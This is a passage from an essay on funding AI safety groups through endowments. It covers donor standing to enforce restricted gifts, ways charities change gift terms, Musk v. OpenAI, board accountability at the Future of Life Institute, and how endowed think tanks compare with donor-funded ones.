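People who doubt the campaign is wise can draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Buterin was persuaded to give by one plan, but his gift paid for a different one and provided 20 to 50 times as much money as he expected. The institute's directors didn't have to convince anyone outside their circle that the change was right. The strongest argument for permanent capital is that it protects researchers who publish unwelcome findings, but this dispute is about strategy. An outsider who can refuse to pay for a bad strategy might catch mistakes that five directors with similar views miss.

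The dispute reveals little about whether the directors use their independence well. A donor who wants a say in later decisions can pay in instalments, which recreates renewal pressure, or write terms into the gift. Those terms matter only if someone can enforce them.

### Who can sue over a restricted gift

State attorneys general enforce charitable gifts on the public's behalf, because the people a gift is supposed to help are often too numerous or too loosely defined to sue for themselves. But an attorney general has many other duties and may never hear that a charity has misused a research fund. The donor is more likely to notice, but courts disagree about whether the donor can sue.

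In the late 1980s the Carl J. Herzog Foundation gave the University of Bridgeport in Connecticut about $250,000 for scholarships for disadvantaged students in medical fields. The money went to nursing students until the university closed its nursing school in 1991. The foundation sued, claiming that the university had mixed the gift with its general funds. In *Herzog Foundation v. University of Bridgeport* (1997), the state's highest court ruled that the foundation had no right to bring the case (no standing), even if its claim was true. The foundation had not reserved a right to enforce the terms when it made the gift, so enforcement was up to the attorney general.

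A New York appeals court took a different view in *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (2001). R. Brinkley Smithers had pledged $10 million in 1971 for an alcoholism treatment center. After his death in 1994, the hospital announced it would sell the center's building. His widow, Adele Smithers, asked for the accounts and learned that the hospital had been moving money out of the endowment for other uses. The attorney general got the hospital to return nearly $5 million, but not the income that money would have earned. He later reached a settlement with the hospital that she considered too lenient, and she sued on behalf of her husband's estate. The court let her suit proceed, partly because it thought donors were better placed than the attorney general to watch over their own gifts.

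The Uniform Trust Code (2000), which most states have adopted in some form, lets the settlor, the person who creates a trust, sue to enforce a charitable trust. However, most AI safety groups are nonprofit corporations, and a gift to a corporation doesn't always create a trust. A donor who wants to be sure of having standing should therefore write a right to sue into the gift agreement, which even the *Herzog* court would have respected.

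The agreement can also name another charity to receive the money if the first one breaks the terms. One donor endowed a chair in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, and specified that the money would pass to another of the state's medical schools if the university failed to meet the conditions. In 2005, a California court let the donor sue. The second charity has a financial reason to check whether the first follows the terms, even after the donor has died.

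### How a charity can change the terms

Suppose a donor gave a university laboratory an endowment in 1986 "for research on the safety of expert systems", which are programs that apply rules written by human specialists. The gift agreement limits the fund to government bonds. The fund is now worth $2 million and could pay out $80,000 a year at 4 percent, but most AI researchers have moved on to machine learning and nobody at the laboratory studies expert systems. UPMIFA provides four ways to change the terms of the gift.

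| Method | Who has to agree | What it could do for this gift |
|---|---|---|
| Donor consent | The donor, in writing | Broaden the purpose to all AI safety, or remove the restriction |
| Deviation | A court, after notice to the attorney general | Remove the bonds-only rule |
| Cy pres | A court, after notice to the attorney general | Replace "expert systems" with a similar purpose |
| Shortcut for small old funds | The laboratory, after notice to the attorney general | Nothing, because the fund is too large |

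Getting the donor's consent is the quickest way to change the restrictions on a gift, and it allows the biggest changes, as long as the money still serves one of the charity's own charitable purposes. The charity usually loses this option when the donor dies, which is often when an old agenda most needs changing.

Deviation applies to terms about how a charity manages a fund. A court can change such a term if it has become wasteful or gets in the way of managing the money, or if circumstances the donor didn't foresee mean that a change would further the gift's purpose. The bonds-only rule is an easy case, since a diversified portfolio would probably pay for more research on expert systems. But the laboratory would still have to spend the extra income on expert systems.

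To change the purpose itself, the laboratory would have to ask a court to apply cy pres, a doctrine that allows courts to change a gift's purpose if it has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible or wasteful. The laboratory would struggle to show this, because expert systems are still used in tax software and industrial control, and someone could study their safety. It would have a stronger case if it had advertised the funding for several years and no qualified researcher had applied.

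If the court agreed, it would look for a purpose consistent with what the donor wrote. Research on the safety of AI models that give medical or legal advice would fit well, because these models do the job that expert systems were meant to do. Research on AI safety in general is further from what the donor wrote, but would be reasonable if the donor's letters show a broad concern about mistakes by machines. A campaign to regulate AI would be much harder to justify, because the donor asked for research.

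The shortcut would apply if the fund had shrunk to $20,000. In UPMIFA's standard version, it covers funds more than 20 years old and worth less than $25,000, though some states set a higher limit, such as $100,000 in New York. The purpose must still have become, for example, impracticable or wasteful, but the laboratory can decide that for itself. It then notifies the attorney general, waits 60 days and makes the change. This avoids a court case, which could easily cost more than the fund is worth.

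### The Buck Trust, the Barnes Foundation and Princeton

Courts may refuse cy pres even when the money could do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares worth about $10 million for charitable purposes in Marin County, a wealthy area north of San Francisco. After Shell bought the oil company in 1979, the gift was worth about $260 million. In 1984 the San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the income, asked a court to let it spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. The attorney general opposed the request. In 1986, after a long trial, the court refused, because Marin still had charitable uses for the money and cy pres doesn't apply just because another use would be more effective. The foundation gave up its role, and a new Marin Community Foundation took over.

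Buck's gift grew to about 26 times its original value and, like Buterin's, turned out far larger than anyone expected. Her written terms still applied after that growth, and the unexpected size of Buterin's gift wouldn't add terms he never wrote. Like Buck's gift, a safety fund restricted to a mediocre research agenda could remain bound by its terms, because better opportunities elsewhere wouldn't be enough to lift the restriction.

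The Barnes Foundation, by contrast, escaped a very specific restriction. Albert Barnes founded it in 1922 to teach art appreciation. He required that after his death the paintings stay exactly where he had hung them in his gallery in Merion, outside Philadelphia. He also limited how the foundation could invest. By the late 1990s it had nearly used up its endowment of about $10 million, and it wasn't allowed to sell its art, which was worth billions of dollars. Three large foundations offered to help it raise $150 million if the collection moved to central Philadelphia. In 2004 a county court approved the move under the doctrine of deviation rather than cy pres, because it treated the location as a means to Barnes's educational purpose. The new gallery opened in 2012.

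A judge who thought the gallery in Merion was the purpose of the gift could have decided the other way. The attorney general supported the move, and the court later ruled that a group of opponents had no standing to reopen the case, so nobody was left to argue for the original terms. Barnes had written strict rules to keep Philadelphia's establishment away from his collection, but those rules helped make the foundation poor, which forced it to seek money from that establishment. An endowed safety group whose restrictions prevent it from investing sensibly or changing its work could also end up needing outside funders.

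Even donors with strong rights can find them expensive to enforce. In 1961 Charles and Marie Robertson gave $35 million in shares of the A&P supermarket company to support a graduate program at Princeton University that would prepare students for government careers, especially in international affairs. A separate foundation held the money. Princeton chose four of its trustees and the family chose three. These seats gave the family a much stronger position than the Herzog Foundation's, but Princeton's trustees could always outvote the family's.

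The family sued in 2002. It claimed that too few graduates went into government and that Princeton had misspent more than $200 million, and it asked the court to separate the foundation from the university. Princeton denied misusing the money. The two sides settled *Robertson v. Princeton* in December 2008, before trial. Princeton kept full control of the endowment, which had been worth about $900 million that summer. The settlement allocated $40 million of the foundation's money toward the family's legal costs and another $50 million to a new foundation that trains people for government.

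Princeton's legal costs were reportedly similar, so the two sides probably spent around $80 million on the dispute. This is more than the new foundation received, and more than twice the original gift, not adjusted for inflation. The lawsuit redirected some money toward the donors' purpose, but very few AI safety donors or groups could afford one like it.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI raised the question of whether a donor's emails and conversations can bind a charity. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and moved its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there. Musk sued in 2024, claiming that his donations had created a charitable trust that required OpenAI to remain a nonprofit and be open source.

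OpenAI argued that donors can't enforce charitable trusts, and that Musk had given up any rights he had by donating through intermediaries. His money had come through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, and through YC.org, a charity that accepted donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax-exempt status. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments in January 2026 (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). She found that California law lets a settlor, the person who creates a trust, sue to enforce it, and that using an intermediary didn't change this when Musk had advised the donations and the sponsors had carried them out. She reasoned that otherwise a large share of charitable trusts would be much harder to enforce.

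Many large donors to AI safety use donor-advised funds, so this part of the decision could affect them. It suggests that an account holder who attaches terms to a recommended grant may be able to enforce those terms, even though the sponsor owned the money. But it is one federal trial judge's reading of California law, and an appeals court could disagree.

The judge did not decide whether Musk attached any terms. Under the legal principles she applied, a gift for a hospital's general purposes creates no trust, but a gift to the same hospital to support medical research does. Musk testified that he set the two conditions, but OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption mentioned no agreement with him. In September 2017 he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until its leaders made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Sam Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit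 structure. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, also reassured Musk, but wrote in his private notes that November that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit".

These emails are clearer than anything known to have passed between Buterin and the Future of Life Institute. But OpenAI pointed out that the assurances came after Musk had given most of the money, and a promise made after a gift can't easily become one of its terms. The judge left the question for trial. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract a donor can't stop a nonprofit from becoming a for-profit company. The judge had said earlier in the case that if the donations did create a trust, the balance would "certainly tip" toward Musk. A sentence in a 2016 gift agreement might therefore have given him a strong case for blocking the restructuring of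 OpenAI, which investors later valued at $852 billion.

By the time of the trial in spring 2026, Musk's case against OpenAI had narrowed to breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury, whose verdict was only advisory, found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted that finding. The limit was three years for the trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Jurors were instructed on the verdict form to skip the remaining questions if they reached this conclusion, so no court has decided whether Musk's donations came with terms or whether OpenAI broke them.

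Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). He couldn't normally appeal yet, because the judge had left his antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims for a second phase, so on May 19 he asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the first. By about mid-August she had not entered one and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary in Chinese. She had also appointed another federal judge to mediate the remaining claims. A separate antitrust case brought by Musk's companies is set for trial in Texas in March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

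The time limit is a serious problem for donors who suspect that a charity is drifting from its purpose. Charities often change gradually, so a donor may not have enough evidence to sue until the deadline has passed. Musk filed in August 2024, so he had to show that he had no reason to discover the breach before August 2021. But he testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled", and in 2020 he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

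The attorneys general of California and Delaware also had authority over OpenAI's charitable assets. They negotiated conditions and let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025. As in *Smithers*, the donors and the public enforcers wanted different things.

### When a restriction is worth having

If Buterin had restricted his gift to the institute's roadmap, he might have gained little, because the roadmap included AI and a campaign can be a way to reduce AI risk. If he had restricted it to research, the institute would have needed his consent to campaign. Without it, the institute could have argued in court that the companies' lobbying had made research alone inadequate, but the *Buck* decision suggests this argument would fail because research would still have been possible.

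Whether that restriction would have done good depends on who is right about the campaign. A restriction lets the donor decide how the money will be used at the time of the gift, instead of leaving that decision to the board later. The board will know more by then, but it may also have drifted toward whatever its members enjoy or whatever keeps the organization growing. In a slow-moving field, the board's extra knowledge may matter little, so a restriction can protect against drift without losing much. But AI changes so quickly that a donor in 2021 could hardly have specified a sensible research agenda for 2026, let alone 2040.

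Terms about conduct will probably stay relevant longer than terms about subject matter. A requirement to "publish all results, including those that embarrass a funder or an AI company" would have made sense for expert systems in 1986 and still makes sense for language models. It also protects the kind of research that an endowment is supposed to make possible. It needs an exception for dangerous information, which a board could abuse, but a court can enforce the requirement without deciding which research is most valuable. A ban on political campaigning is equally easy to check, though it could become unsuitable if the institute is right that a campaign is now necessary.

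A donor could require research on "the safety of automated decision-making, by whatever technique" and let the board broaden that subject after fifteen years. Under those terms, the laboratory with the expert-systems fund would never have needed to go to court.

The donor should be careful about keeping a personal right to approve changes. Asking the donor is quicker than going to court, but a charity that needs the donor's signature whenever its field changes has a reason to avoid displeasing the donor. The donor could instead give the power to an independent person with no financial interest in the organization and no research program of their own to promote.

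## Accountability when no funder has to be persuaded

Vitalik Buterin couldn't stop the Future of Life Institute's campaign, because he had given the money without conditions and the institute didn't need him to give again. The institute still answers to tax officials, auditors and several others, so critics of permanent capital are wrong to take such cases as proof that an endowed organization answers to nobody. But each of these parties can ask about only part of what the institute does.

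Describing an organization's accountability means specifying who can demand an explanation from it, what the explanation must cover, and what happens if it is unsatisfactory. A grant-funded safety group is accountable to its funder for the quality of its research, and the funder can decline to renew the grant. The group is also accountable to the tax authority for its use of charitable money, and the authority can impose a tax or revoke its exemption. If an endowment replaces the grants, the group no longer answers to a funder but is still accountable to the tax authority in the same way.

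### Who can still demand an explanation

| Who | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Filings, complaints and, in an investigation, internal records | Sue to recover money or remove directors |
| Internal Revenue Service | The annual return and, in an examination, the books | Tax excessive pay or revoke the exemption |
| Auditor | The accounts and the evidence behind them | Refuse a clean opinion |
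| Peer reviewers | The papers a group submits | Recommend rejection |
| Staff | Nearly everything | Object, resign or go public |
| Journalists | Public records and whatever people tell them | Publish |
| Readers of lobbying registers | Declared activities and funding | Complain or ask questions |

Attorneys general look for misuse of a charity's money, such as paying a director's private expenses. They have no mandate to improve a charity's choices, and would be unlikely to sue a safety group for spending its endowment on a dull research program.

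The Internal Revenue Service can act when a charity overpays its insiders. If a director gets $400,000 for work worth $300,000, the director has to repay the extra $100,000 and owes a tax of 25 percent on it. The tax rises to 200 percent if the director doesn't repay in time. The test is whether the pay matches the market value of the work, so a well-qualified researcher who earns the market rate while spending ten years on a hopeless idea passes it.

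Auditors check less than many readers assume. The auditors of the Future of Life Institute's 2025 accounts say they examined a sample of the evidence and offer reasonable, not absolute, assurance that the figures contain no material misstatement. They give no opinion on whether the institute's internal controls are effective. They can confirm how much it spent on marketing, but not whether the marketing changed anyone's mind.

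Peer reviewers judge research, but they see only the papers a group chooses to submit, and AI safety groups often publish on their own websites instead. A rejection also does not affect the group's budget. Staff see far more than any outsider, including projects that failed without public notice, but the board they would be criticizing sets their salaries.

The people who judge an endowed group's research have no control over its money, and the officials who can intervene in its finances don't assess the research. A funder can do both, at least in principle.

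### The old argument that endowments breed slackness

Adam Smith made the best-known case against endowments in Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He thought people work about as hard as they need to, so a teacher whose salary doesn't depend on his students has little reason to teach them well. He wrote that most of Oxford's professors had "given up altogether even the pretence of teaching". He didn't expect self-governing colleges to correct this, because each teacher would overlook his colleagues' neglect as long as they overlooked his.

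The economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen gave the problem a modern form in *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983). A company's shareholders own whatever remains after it has paid everyone else, so they gain when managers waste less, and an outsider can buy the company and dismiss the managers. A nonprofit has no such owners. Fama and Jensen argued that donor-funded nonprofits make up for this by separating the people who carry out decisions from those who approve and monitor them. Their boards contain few employees and many large donors, who serve without pay. By continuing to give, these directors show other donors that they take the job seriously.

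An endowment weakens this arrangement. Directors no longer have to give anything themselves or reassure anyone else who might. The argument against endowed research groups then runs as follows:

1. People do worse work when nobody can penalize them for it.
2. Funders who can decline to renew a grant penalize bad work.
3. An endowment removes this penalty, and no other check replaces it.

The second premise tacitly assumes that funders can recognize bad research and will penalize it rather than something else. Smith's own example doesn't support this, because students sit through the lectures they pay for, whereas a funder may lack the expertise to check the research it buys. Smith also thought that outside authorities with the power to discipline teachers, such as a bishop or a minister, would use it ignorantly and capriciously, because they didn't attend the lectures and might not understand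 the subject.

Funders also penalize things other than bad research, such as the public statements that cost one group its Survival and Flourishing Fund grant.

How accurate a funder's judgment has to be depends on how much harm its mistakes do. Suppose a funder reviews 100 projects, of which 20 are bad, and stops 60 percent of the bad ones (12 projects) and 10 percent of the good ones (8 projects). If losing a good project does twice as much harm as letting a bad one continue, the funder's scrutiny does 16 units of harm and 12 of good. To do more good than harm, it would have to stop fewer than 7.5 percent of the good projects. If the good projects it stops are mostly ones with unwelcome findings, it is ending the work that an endowment is supposed to protect.

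A board makes mistakes too, and it has a stake in the projects it chose. A funder that supports thirty groups can compare them and move money from the worst to the best, which no single endowed group can do. The case for letting funders judge groups is therefore fairly good when there are several funders with expert staff, but weaker when one funder provides most of a field's money and its errors affect the whole field.

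### Evidence on executive pay and program spending

Most empirical work on endowments and slackness uses American tax returns, which show pay and spending but not the quality of the work. *Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms* (Core, Guay and Verdi, 2006) covers 8,727 charities between 1992 and 2001. More than 60 percent of its observations come from health and education, and it excludes grant-making foundations.

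The researchers measured each charity's endowment as its cash, savings and securities divided by a year's expenses. They predicted how large it should be from the charity's size, the instability of its income, its access to loans, its field and its state, and called anything above that prediction "excess endowment". They then compared the quarter of charities with the largest excess to the rest, controlling for size, field, state and year.

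| Measure | Average charity | Difference for the top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of spending that goes to programs | 81.3% | 1.77 percentage points lower |
| Chief executive's pay | – | About 8% higher |
| Officers' and directors' pay as a share of spending | 2.89% | 0.40 percentage points higher |

Of the charities that entered the top quarter, 62 percent were still in it five years later, and those that stayed didn't grow much faster than others, so saving for expansion didn't explain the excess. The charities holding the excess were also less efficient than the rest, which didn't fit the idea that donors let them hold more because they were unusually well supervised. Core and his colleagues concluded that managers were serving themselves at the charity's expense, which economists call an agency problem.

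The effects are small. At a charity that spends $10 million a year, 1.77 percentage points means $177,000 goes to administration and fundraising instead of programs. A chief executive who would otherwise earn $200,000 gets $16,000 more. A donor who expected independence to make a group's research 3 percent more valuable would accept these costs.

The findings mostly held when Core and colleagues removed hospitals, though the result for officers and directors was no longer statistically significant. When they repeated the tests on unrestricted assets only, in a smaller sample, the links with high pay and low program spending appeared stronger, which is a point in favour of true endowments over quasi-endowments.

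A later study, *A Replication of “Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-profit Firms”* (Calabrese and Gupta, 2019), casts doubt on the whole pattern. It reproduced the finding on pay, but the results reversed when Calabrese and Gupta changed the model to fit the theory better. Excess endowments then went with a higher share of spending on programs, faster growth and lower pay. Because the direction of the results depends on the model, they can't settle the dispute for either side.

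Even a stable correlation between endowment size and executive pay would not show that large endowments cause high pay. A talented and expensive chief executive may have built the endowment, or a famous name may attract both gifts and costly staff. High pay also doesn't necessarily mean that a charity has escaped discipline, because discipline may be weak at all charities. *The Price of Doing Good*, an article on executive pay at nonprofits, reports no significant link between chief executives' pay and their success at raising funds or running an efficient administration.

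The studies also apply poorly to AI safety groups. The typical endowment in the sample ranged from about three months of spending in health to 16 months in the arts, while a group that lives on a 4 percent payout needs 25 years' worth. The prediction didn't account for the value of independence, so a group endowed to publish unwelcome findings would by definition count as having an excess endowment. The share of spending on programs is also a poor guide to quality. The Future of Life Institute's share was 96 percent in 2025, well above average, but that wouldn't reassure critics of its campaign. The share was high because the institute did no fundraising and classified almost all its marketing as program work.

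### Whether state oversight makes a difference

The economists Raymond Fisman and Glenn Hubbard asked what happens when public officials can monitor a charity more closely. They assumed that donors face a trade-off, because savings let a charity maintain its services when income falls but are easier for managers to divert than money the charity has to spend at once.

*Precautionary savings and the governance of nonprofit organizations* (2005) found that executives' pay followed donations more closely in states with weak oversight. Charities in those states also put a smaller share of donations into their endowments, which would make sense if donors there didn't trust managers with savings.

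A preliminary draft, *Endowments, Governance, and the Nonprofit Form*, describes the method, though its figures may differ from the published ones. It scores each state by how many of eight legal powers over charities its attorney general had, according to a 1974 survey, and follows the pay of the highest-paid officer at 2,868 charities from 1992 to 1996. Among charities that got at least a tenth of their revenue from donations, a doubling of donations went with about 3 percent more pay in states with none of the powers and no increase in states with all eight.

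This complicates the argument from slackness, because the money that seems to have gone into pay was new donations, at charities whose managers had to keep attracting donors. The draft also shows that savings help charities maintain their spending. When revenue fell by 10 percent, spending fell by about 8 percent at charities with small endowments, but by only about 5 percent at those with large ones.

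Disclosure may provide some of the oversight that donors otherwise would. Desai and Yetman (2005), in *Constraining Managers without Owners*, compared state laws and found that insiders were paid less where reporting rules were stricter. They also found that charities spent more on their purposes where the law more firmly barred insiders from taking profits. States differ in many other ways, so neither finding proves that the rules caused the difference. But both suggest that a donor worried about an endowed group's conduct should consider where it is registered and what it must publish.

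None of these rules address poor investment returns. *The Risk, Reward, and Asset Allocation of Nonprofit Endowment Funds*, a much larger recent study by Lo, Matveyev and Zeume, used tax filings from 374,351 nonprofits between 2008 and 2020. Most endowments earned less than a simple market index, and small funds that managed their own money did worst. But organizations with endowments were better at expanding spending on their mission, contrary to what Smith would have predicted.

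### The Future of Life Institute's board

A self-perpetuating board chooses its own successors, with no owners, members or voters above it. The Lightcone Foundation, the charity that holds much of the institute's capital, has such a board. It reported in its 2022 tax return, reproduced by Siviq, that it had no members, that nobody outside the board could appoint directors, and that no board decision needed anyone else's approval. The institute also names no outside electors for its own board of five. The five people on that board in 2022 had founded the institute together in 2014.

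The boards overlap so much that an ordinary conflict-of-interest rule would be hard to apply between them. Such rules usually require a director with a stake in a decision to leave the room. If every Lightcone director with a tie to the institute had done so in 2022, nobody could have voted on a grant to it. Lightcone reported that it had identified no conflicts that year, which may be correct, since it made no grant to the institute then and the law permits such overlaps. Conflict rules mainly exist to stop directors from enriching themselves, so a board can follow them without having any director who might think the institute's plans are mistaken.

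The institute also pays some of its directors. Its 2025 accounts list $333,185 in consulting fees to one unnamed director and $470,826 in payroll costs for another. Together that is 1.7 percent of the institute's spending, or 4.1 percent excluding its grants to other charities. The average for all officers and directors in the study by Core and his colleagues was 2.89 percent, so the sums aren't obviously out of line, although the comparison is rough.

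Who approves the payments matters more than their size. Under federal rules, pay is presumed reasonable if directors without a conflict approve it, compare it with pay elsewhere and record their reasons. In 2022 the institute paid three of its five directors, two of whom were married to each other. At most, the two unpaid directors could have approved the others' pay without the mutual indulgence that Smith complained of. Fama and Jensen's ideal board has a few paid insiders and a majority of unpaid outsiders.

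The institute is more open than its structure requires. It publishes its conflict-of-interest policy and has its accounts audited every year. It describes its lobbying and sources of funds in the EU Transparency Register, and its full accounts appear in the German parliament's lobby register. Outsiders know about the payments to directors and the executive director's seats on seven other boards because the institute disclosed them. But a reader who objects to what the accounts show can't vote on how the institute is run and has no grant to withhold from it.

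### The offer to a Swedish newspaper's foundation

The institute's checks came under public scrutiny in January 2023. In August 2022, it had told the Nya Dagbladet Foundation in Sweden that it intended to grant $100,000 for a media project. The foundation shared its leadership with an online newspaper that VICE World News described as right-wing extremist. The institute withdrew in November and never paid anything. A Swedish website asked about the proposal on December 15 and published an article on January 13.

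The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) sets out the institute's seven steps for making a grant. The institute receives a proposal, vets it, decides that it intends to fund it, informs the applicant, investigates further, offers a binding agreement and finally pays. The rejected proposal passed the first four steps but failed the fifth, when staff found that the newspaper involved had endorsed "ethnopluralism", a far-right doctrine of keeping ethnic groups separate. Until then, the institute had considered the newspaper right of centre and critical of the establishment.

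The president's brother had written for the newspaper, which led to accusations of nepotism. According to the institute, he wrote without pay and the proposal included no money for him.

Critics objected that the institute's letter to the foundation said the grant had been approved and that the institute intended to transfer the money promptly once the foundation was registered. That wording is hard to reconcile with a process in which an important check was still to come. The institute replied that the letter wasn't binding. Even if it wasn't, the institute made a mistake by promising the money in writing before finding out who the applicant was.

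The institute's own investigation stopped the payment, if its account of the timing is right. Press coverage didn't prevent the grant, but it led the institute to explain itself publicly and promise to ask for more information about unfamiliar organizations earlier and use outside reviewers in some cases. The institute mentioned no regulator or auditor in its account. An auditor would probably not have noticed the grant, because $100,000 was less than 0.03 percent of the institute's grants that year.

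A funder probably wouldn't have caught the problem either, because funders rarely vet each grant that a grantee makes. But an institute that had to raise money every year might have vetted applicants more carefully, for fear of embarrassing its donors. The institute clearly cared about its reputation despite having an endowment, and wrote that it deeply regretted any loss of confidence among its supporters. But its full answer took more than a month, which it attributed to its president, treasurer and secretary all being largely unavailable. This is a risk of relying on a very small board.

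### Changing who sits on the board, and who reviews its work

Term limits are the mildest remedy. The Harvard Corporation, the university's self-perpetuating governing board, normally limits its members to twelve years. The same limit at the Future of Life Institute would this year remove any founder who has served continuously since 2014. Term limits bring in people who didn't design the current strategy and so find it easier to drop. But the old directors still choose the new ones and can pick friends who agree with them. A young organization may also lose the people who understand its work best.

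Outside appointment deals with this by letting another body choose the members. Alfred Nobel's fortune pays for the Peace Prize, but Norway's parliament appoints the five members of the committee that awards it, as his will required. The committee members don't have to persuade a funder, but they can't choose their successors. The drawback is that other people hold the appointing body responsible for the committee's decisions. After the committee honoured the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo in 2010, China punished Norway by freezing relations for years, although the Norwegian government had no say in the award. A parliament that wanted to avoid a repeat could appoint more cautious members.

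A safety group could spread this risk by giving several universities or scientific societies one board seat each. The outsiders would need a majority to avoid being outvoted, as the Robertson family could be at Princeton. But even a minority can see the board's papers and ask awkward questions, which is more than the public can do.

Some charities let their members elect the board. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, does this, and in a bitter 2004 election, candidates who wanted it to campaign for less immigration ran for seats. They lost, but the contest showed how outsiders can try to capture a well-known organization by recruiting voters. A small research group would be easier to capture. If it had 2,000 voting members who each paid $50 a year, an AI company's allies could outnumber them for about $100,000. The group could restrict membership to qualified researchers, but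 then it would depend on the approval of its peers, whom its findings may offend.

Unlike these changes to the board, published external reviews ensure that someone competent examines the research. The International Monetary Fund, which doesn't depend on annual donations, has an Independent Evaluation Office that reports to its executive board rather than its management. In 2011 the office published a harsh report on the Fund's failure to foresee the 2008 financial crisis, which it blamed partly on groupthink among the Fund's economists. An endowed safety group is also most likely to fail because a small circle of colleagues share bad ideas.

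Reviews are cheap compared with an endowment. Five outside researchers each working ten days at $1,500 a day would cost $75,000, less than the $91,568 the Future of Life Institute spent on accounting services in 2025. The reviewers would need access to unpublished and abandoned projects, because a group's published papers are the work it is proudest of. They might also have to keep some dangerous details confidential.

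A board that picks its own reviewers can choose people who already admire its work. To prevent this, a donor can use the gift agreement to require a review every five years, name a scientific society to select the reviewers, and oblige the organization to publish the reviewers' report with the board's reply. The donor could also let the society appoint two directors if the board ignores a critical report. The donor would then have no say in what the organization concludes, and the board would have to explain itself to people who understand the work.

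## Endowed and donor-funded think tanks compared

Almost no AI safety group has relied on an endowment long enough to show whether endowments make research freer. Think tanks, which study public policy and try to influence it, offer more evidence. A few rely on endowments more than a century old, others raise nearly all their money from donors, and many publish their accounts and donor lists.

### Signs of independence that outsiders can check

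If endowments secure independence, endowed think tanks should differ from donor-funded ones in ways outsiders can see. They should more often publish findings that hurt their donors' interests, keep staff who have angered a donor, and study subjects nobody offered to pay for. They should also be willing to disclose who funds them and on what terms.

The Pittsburgh Survey is an early example of research that industry would probably not have funded. In 1907 and 1908, investigators documented accidents and twelve-hour shifts in the city's steel mills, funded mostly by the newly endowed Russell Sage Foundation. But one study can't show that endowed institutes are, on average, more willing to do such research.

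Each sign can mislead. An institute might soften its criticism of a donor before publishing it. Researchers leave for many reasons, and both the researcher and the institute usually have a motive to give the most flattering one. Disclosure is the easiest sign to measure but the weakest evidence, because an institute can name all its donors and still write what they want to read.

### How much of the budget an endowment pays for

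The six institutes in the table all do policy or social research. Brookings covers most areas of public policy, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace covers foreign affairs, and the Russell Sage Foundation funds and conducts social science. The Peterson Institute studies international economics, and Resources for the Future (RFF) studies environmental economics. The Quincy Institute argues for an American foreign policy that relies less on military force.

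The figures for the three largest funds come from the Brookings Institution's *Financial Statements and Report of Independent Certified Public Accountants* (2025), the Carnegie Endowment's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) and the Russell Sage Foundation's *Statement of Financial Position* (2025). Those for RFF and the Quincy Institute come from RFF's *Financial Reporting* and the Quincy Institute's *Annual Report 2025*. Those for Peterson come from Civic Intelligence, a site that collects tax filings.

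| Institute and year | Fund | Annual spending | Years of spending in the fund | Share of spending the fund covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell Sage, to August 2023 | $408.8 million | $18.5 million | 22 | 89% |
| Carnegie, to June 2024 | $485.4 million | $49.9 million | 9.7 | 35% |
| Peterson, 2014 | $73.4 million (all net assets) | $12.4 million | 5.9 | Up to 30% (estimate) |
| Brookings, to June 2025 | $466.6 million | $105.2 million | 4.4 | 22% |
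| RFF, 2025 fund and 2026 budget | $56.2 million | $16.3 million | 3.5 | 17% (estimate) |
| Quincy, 2024 | None; net assets of $4.8 million | $5.4 million (revenue) | 0.9 | About 0% |

The estimates assume a 5 percent payout. Peterson's estimate is a maximum because the institute's net assets include some that earn no investment income, such as its building. Its budget has since grown slightly, to about $13.9 million in 2023, according to Impala's *Peter G Peterson Institute for International Economics*.

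Brookings has a larger endowment than Russell Sage, but its budget is nearly six times as large, so the endowment covers only a quarter as large a share of it. At a 5 percent payout, Brookings would need an endowment of about $2.1 billion to cover its whole budget.

In its accounts, Brookings calls its endowment a core source of money that is "independent from and not reliant upon external revenue sources", and also describes "the ongoing pursuit of contributions and grants" as the most significant element of its business model. Gifts, grants and contracts supplied 74 percent of its operating revenue in 2025, and it spent $8.4 million on fundraising, more than a third of what the endowment paid out. Resources for the Future, whose endowment is an eighth the size of Brookings's, also gets about 74 percent of its operating revenue from grants and contributions.

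The endowment does make Brookings more stable. Each year's payout is 70 percent of the previous year's, adjusted for inflation, plus 30 percent of what a 5 percent payout would be at the endowment's current value. If a $450 million fund paying out $22.5 million lost 30 percent of its value, the next payout would fall by only 9 percent before the inflation adjustment, or about $2 million, which is 2 percent of the total budget. The board could also spend far more in an emergency, because $303.7 million of the endowment is a quasi-endowment.

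The Russell Sage Foundation is the only institute in the table that could lose all its donors and carry on much as before. Its founder, Margaret Olivia Sage, required it to keep her original $10 million forever. That is about $330 million in 2023 prices, and the fund is now larger than that, after paying for more than a century of research. Its investments lost $45.5 million in the year to August 2022, yet the following year it raised its spending from $15.4 million to $18.5 million. By 2024 it was spending $19.9 million, according to ProPublica's *Russell Sage Foundation*. It reports no fundraising costs. However, nearly half its budget goes on grants and awards, mostly for researchers elsewhere, who have to apply to it as they would to any other funder.

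### Donors pay for programs

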